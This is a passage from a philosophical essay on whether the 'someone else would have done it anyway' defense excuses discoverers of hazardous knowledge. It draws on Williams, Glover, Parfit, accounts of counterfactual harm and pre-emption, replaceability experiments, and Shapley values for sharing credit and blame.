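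George has a better argument than most discoverers, because he could say that his work would slow the research down, while they say that theirs made no difference. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, he should therefore take the job. Williams doubts this, objecting that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. He connects this idea with integrity, because George would have to set aside his deepest convictions on account of what a stranger would do.

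Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, examined the excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He noted that it would defend almost anything, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. People often reply by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover thought this reply usually failed, because a fair description of the act has to include the circumstances. If every chemist took such a job whenever an equally good chemist would otherwise take it, nothing would change.

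Glover found an argument from side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the rival might never have done. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people for years, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. Some side effects are also self-reinforcing, and Glover calls these spirals. Each person who joins in makes it easier for the next to do so, as could happen when AI developers' rules let them relax safeguards because a competitor has none.

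But he admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might refuse without anybody noticing. Williams also thought George was too little known to set a precedent.

### If nobody is worse off, who was harmed?

The defense is strongest when it relies on the counterfactual comparative account of harm, a common view that an event harms someone overall if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This explains why a painful operation that saves a patient's life does not harm the patient overall. Suppose that terrorists use a published method to kill a thousand people, and would have killed the same people on the same day using a rival's paper. The discoverer can point out that critics can't name anyone the publication left worse off.

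But the same reasoning excuses murderers. Suppose an assassin shoots a minister at noon, and a second assassin, working independently, is waiting on another roof and would have shot her a minute later. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced. The minister has lost perhaps forty years of life, but on the counterfactual account the first assassin took only one minute from her and the second took nothing, so neither is responsible for the rest.

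The first assassin can't excuse himself by denying that he caused her death. Andreas and Günther discuss a similar case in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, in which Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course and breaks a window that Billy's would have broken. Suzy's throw was not a cause under a simple counterfactual test. That is a good reason to reject the test, since her rock hit the glass. Likewise, if attackers worked from a particular paper, the paper helped to cause the attack even if a rival's was about to appear. The defense has to claim that the paper's author caused the deaths without harming anyone.

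### Revising the account of harm

One response keeps the counterfactual account but adds a weaker kind of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, considers a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna says the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect, since it was one of a group of events that together took away his future, but did not harm him overall unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. Batman would have had little reason to care which one killed him. Likewise, a victim of the terrorists might have no reason to wish that the rival had published first.

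Hanna does change the account for free choices. In another case, a man named Knight loses his temper and chokes a philosopher. Without the restraint he learned in anger management, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The original account implies, absurdly, that the choking benefited the victim. Hanna instead compares the choking with what would have happened if Knight had not tried to hurt the philosopher at all.

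Under the revised account, a discoverer could not argue, "If I hadn't published this, I would have published something worse," but could still point to a rival, because Hanna applies the heart attack verdict to cases where one person's free act pre-empts another person's. The account therefore barely weakens the anyway defense.

Philosophers have tried many other repairs, but none has won general agreement. Johansson and Risberg (2019), in *The preemption problem*, argued that none of those proposed by then worked. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version meant to solve the problem. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives that matter to the question the situation raises.

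In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) suspect that harm shouldn't be defined by counterfactuals at all. They suggest that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and that what would have happened otherwise can't fully capture this. On this view, the first assassin harmed the minister by killing her, even if another assassin was waiting on the other roof. Most people would agree, but the view is harder to apply to a discoverer. A paper leads to harm only through readers who decide to misuse it, and it is unclear on this view how long such a chain of events can be before the author no longer counts as having harmed the victims.

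### What people do together

Derek Parfit proposed a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither man alone made him worse off, but together they did. Parfit argued that each therefore acted wrongly, as a member of a group that caused harm. If two laboratories publish the same dangerous method in the same week, the public could have a complaint against the pair even if it had none against either alone.

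It is hard to say who belongs to the group. Parfit would have lived if neither man had fired and a certain blackbird had not sung, but the blackbird is innocent. Counting only the smallest group whose absence would have left the victim better off excludes the blackbird, but Carlson and colleagues show that this rule can still include some who don't belong and leave out some who do.

Suppose one gunman kills a victim, and a second, who would otherwise have done it, then fires into the corpse. The victim would have survived only if neither had fired, so under the rule both belong to the harmful group. A scientist whose paper came out after an attack could likewise belong to the group, along with the one whose paper the attackers read. Now suppose two people inject a victim with substances that are harmless separately but deadly when mixed. Removing either injection would have saved the victim,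 so each person counts as harming the victim individually, and under the rule the two together are not a harmful group. Two papers could be like this if one explained how to alter a virus, the other explained how to grow it, and neither was useful to an attacker without the other.

Parfit later gave up the idea. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He distinguished what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe, and thought that blame depends on the second. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone. Both are then as guilty as a successful murderer, whichever bullet killed the victim.

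Parfit's distinction matters for discoverers because they often learn about their rivals afterwards. Suppose a scientist publishes a dangerous method believing that nobody else is close, and two years later a historian finds a rival's finished manuscript in a drawer. The paper probably did less harm than it seemed to, but the decision to publish was no better, because the scientist was willing to do all of that harm. Conversely, a scientist who had good evidence of a rival that turned out not to exist may have done enormous harm but deserve little blame. Facts about rivals can excuse a discoverer only if the discoverer had reason to believe them at the time.

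Parfit's answer is less satisfying when both gunmen know everything. If they agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the agreement made the other more likely to fire. But if they had no agreement and each was certain the other would fire anyway, neither shortened Parfit's life, and both knew it. Parfit could only ask about their motives. A scientist who publishes today for fame, certain that a rival will publish tomorrow, would be in much the same position.

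### Taking part

Other philosophers think that it can be wrong to take part in something regardless of the difference one makes. Williams's idea of special responsibility suggests this view. Glover calls a similar view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with one's own help. Under this principle, we can immediately condemn the first assassin, and George may refuse. The principle also makes the long argument over how close a rival was mostly unnecessary.

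Its main problem is that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. Williams described a traveller, Jim, who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free the rest if Jim will kill one. Williams claimed only that it wasn't obvious that Jim should accept. Glover thought that a refusal on principle would be too self-regarding. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away, when other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them off, saying that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

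Williams replied that this kind of criticism begs the question. Someone who calls Jim squeamish is already looking at his moral feelings as a utilitarian would, as unpleasant experiences to weigh against other things. Glover answered that people are often right to discount such feelings. An atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning, but needn't go to church because of it. Glover also thought people accept the principle partly because they confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake.

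The principle is also hard to apply to most hazardous discoveries. George would clearly be taking part in weapons work, because his employer wants weapons. It is much less clear what Fermi and Anderson were taking part in when they measured how carbon absorbs neutrons. Special responsibility for one's own acts can also help the discoverer. She can't excuse herself by saying that a rival would have made the discovery anyway, but she can say that the attackers did the killing and she only wrote a paper. To answer that, a critic has to hold people partly responsible for what they foreseeably help others to do. The consequences of her discovery then matter again, and so does whether a rival would have brought them about anyway.

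### When the facts are less than perfect

So far the rival has been certain to publish, and to do so almost at once. Discoverers are rarely that lucky, and the defense gets weaker when either condition fails. The expected harm of publishing is:

chance that nobody else would publish × full harm + chance that somebody would × harm of the earlier arrival

Suppose that attackers using a certain method would kill an average of 200 people a year until defenses are ready in twenty years, or 4,000 people in all. A rival is 90 percent likely to publish the same method a year after the discoverer does. There is a 10 percent chance that the discoverer's publication is responsible for all 4,000 deaths, and a 90 percent chance that it is responsible for only the extra year's 200. The expected toll is 400 plus 180, or 580 deaths. The discoverer can truthfully say that it would almost certainly have happened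 anyway. That reduces the expected deaths attributable to the publication by more than four-fifths, but 580 deaths are still a very serious matter.

A shorter acceleration can still matter, because small effects add up. Glover gives the example of a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each feels innocent because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. Likewise, if a hundred researchers each bring a danger forward by three days, together they bring it forward by about ten months.

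Glover's argument works only where each contribution adds something. When one discovery is enough to create the danger, a second discoverer may add nothing, like an extra vote for a candidate who has already won.

The defense also weakens if the others might have held back too. Parfit points out that in some cases two people can improve the outcome only by acting together, and trying alone does no harm. Each should then try if there is even a slight chance that the other will. Suppose the rival in the example is ready to publish now and there is a 5 percent chance that both laboratories would stay silent. By holding back, the discoverer saves 200 lives on average and gives up the credit for a paper. For Joliot in 1939, the chance was much better than slight, since the rival group had asked him to wait.

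George's situation is different because refusing alone does harm, since the keener chemist then gets the job. To justify refusing, he would need a fairly good chance that others would refuse too or that the laboratory would struggle to replace him. Evidence on researchers who die or leave suggests that replacing them is sometimes hard.

### How people judge

Most people seem to give some weight to replaceability. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ran three experiments with 100 people each. Half of the participants read about a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor who build a ship together, and learned which other villagers could have done the same jobs. They then rated how responsible each was for the finished ship, from 0 to 100. The other half judged gears in a machine, some of which had spares. All the contributors played an equal part, so a participant who cared only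 about what actually happened would have rated them equally.

The model behind the experiments predicts that responsibility falls as this number rises:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here n is the number of possible replacements, and each p is the probability that a particular one would have stepped in. With two spare carpenters, each with a 50 percent chance of stepping in, replaceability is 75 percent.

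In the first experiment, each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement lowered them most. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the craftspeople's average ratings. For 32 of the 50 participants who judged the craftspeople, the model fitted better than one in which everyone is equally responsible. The equal model fitted the other 18 better. One participant wrote that all three trades were needed, so they shared the success equally however many people were available.

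The second experiment tested whether people considered how likely the replacements were to help, as well as how many there were. Some replacements were busy and so less likely to help. A craftsperson with four busy replacements got an average responsibility rating of 69.5, compared with 63.3 for one with four free replacements. The third experiment varied how busy the actual contributor had been. According to a rival theory, people who were always likely to help should get less responsibility, because it is harder to imagine them not helping. Instead, ratings tended to be higher when the contributor had been likely to help, though this effect was clear only for gears and uncertain for people.

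Participants held replaceable craftspeople less responsible, but the reduction was much smaller than the anyway defense needs. In the fitted model of the first experiment, the responsibility score is about 88 for a craftsperson nobody could have replaced and about 60 for one somebody would certainly have replaced, a drop of about a third. In the second experiment, the corresponding scores are 77 and 64, a drop of about a sixth.

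These experiments covered only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad ones, though they cite earlier research in which people's blame was more extreme than their praise. Participants also rated gears much as they rated people. Since nobody thinks a gear deserves blame, the ratings probably have more to do with how much each person or gear contributed to the result than with how well anyone behaved.

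Another experiment, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, did involve a bad outcome. More people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. Traders can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't. This excuse evidently influences what people do, which is a reason to worry about it, but that doesn't show the excuse is sound.

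How people judge doesn't settle how they should judge. A strict counterfactual view would assign no responsibility to a craftsperson whom someone else would certainly have replaced, while a view based on taking part would not reduce that person's responsibility at all. Participants' average judgment fell in between, possibly because different people hold different views. Parfit thought our feelings about this are unreliable. We feel much less responsible for a child whom many people could help than for one whom only we can help, but he believed the number of possible helpers makes no moral difference.

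### Credit and blame

Scientists often want credit for being first when a result is good, but mention the rivals close behind them when it turns out badly. Suppose a new way of delivering genes treats an inherited disease but also helps to make a weapon, and a rival was two years behind. The discoverer brought the treatment forward by two years, and the weapon too if nothing else was delaying it. She can't take credit for saving patients and also say she had nothing to do with the weapon.

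Her credit and blame can still differ. If she spent ten years looking for a treatment and could not have foreseen the weapon, she deserves praise for the search and little blame for the weapon. This is consistent because both judgments depend on what she intended, what she knew and how hard she tried. She would be using two standards only if she changed her estimate of the rival's progress depending on whether she was claiming credit or denying blame. Her grant application's account of the competition, written before anyone knew how the finding would turn out, is therefore better evidence than what she says afterwards.

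Hinton is fairly consistent about this. If he sped things up by only a week or two, he deserves little blame and little credit for the difference he made, and he says that Newton and Einstein made much more of a difference than he did.

Prizes usually go to whoever was first, even if the runner-up was a week behind. This can make sense if the aim is to get scientists to work hard and publish promptly. People who set rules for blame may have a different aim, such as making scientists careful. But when a finding is hazardous, the two sets of rules conflict, because a scientist who holds back to avoid blame loses the prize to one who doesn't.

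### Sharing it out

Shapley values are one way to apply the same rule to credit and blame. If the people involved joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the result. A person's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

Suppose A and B both make a discovery, and either of them would have been enough.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
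| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

If either of two people would have made a discovery without the other, Shapley values give each half the credit, or half the responsibility for the harm. The ordinary counterfactual test gives each of them none, because the other would have made the discovery anyway, and so nobody is responsible for it. When both people are needed, the test instead gives each full credit, and the shares add up to two discoveries. Shapley values always add up to one. If any of ten people would have been enough, each gets a tenth, so being replaceable reduces a person's share without removing it.

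This is attractive, but the answer depends on who is counted. The second assassin would have been enough on his own, so he gets half of the responsibility for a shot he never fired. If we leave him out because he did nothing, the first gets all of it, and the calculation no longer accounts for replacement. The answer also depends on how the discoverers are grouped. Three laboratories that make the same finding get a third each, but if two of them merge beforehand, their combined share falls from two-thirds to a half, even if all of them do exactly the same work. Giving every order equal weight is also questionable when A was ten years ahead of B.

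Shapley values can be a bad guide to what to do next. Suppose any one of ten laboratories could produce a vaccine that would save 100 lives. Each laboratory's Shapley value is 10 lives. One of them could instead develop a treatment that nobody else is working on and that would save 5. It would get less credit, but the other nine would still produce the vaccine, so 105 people would live instead of 100. The ordinary counterfactual question is the right one for that decision.

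Dividing the harm exactly between two discoverers would still not settle how much blame each deserves. Parfit warned against assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to share. In his example, two men shoot him, and he thought that each deserved more than only half a murderer's blame. If two scientists recklessly publish the same method on the same day, both may be fully to blame for being reckless. If neither could have known that the method was dangerous, perhaps neither is to blame.
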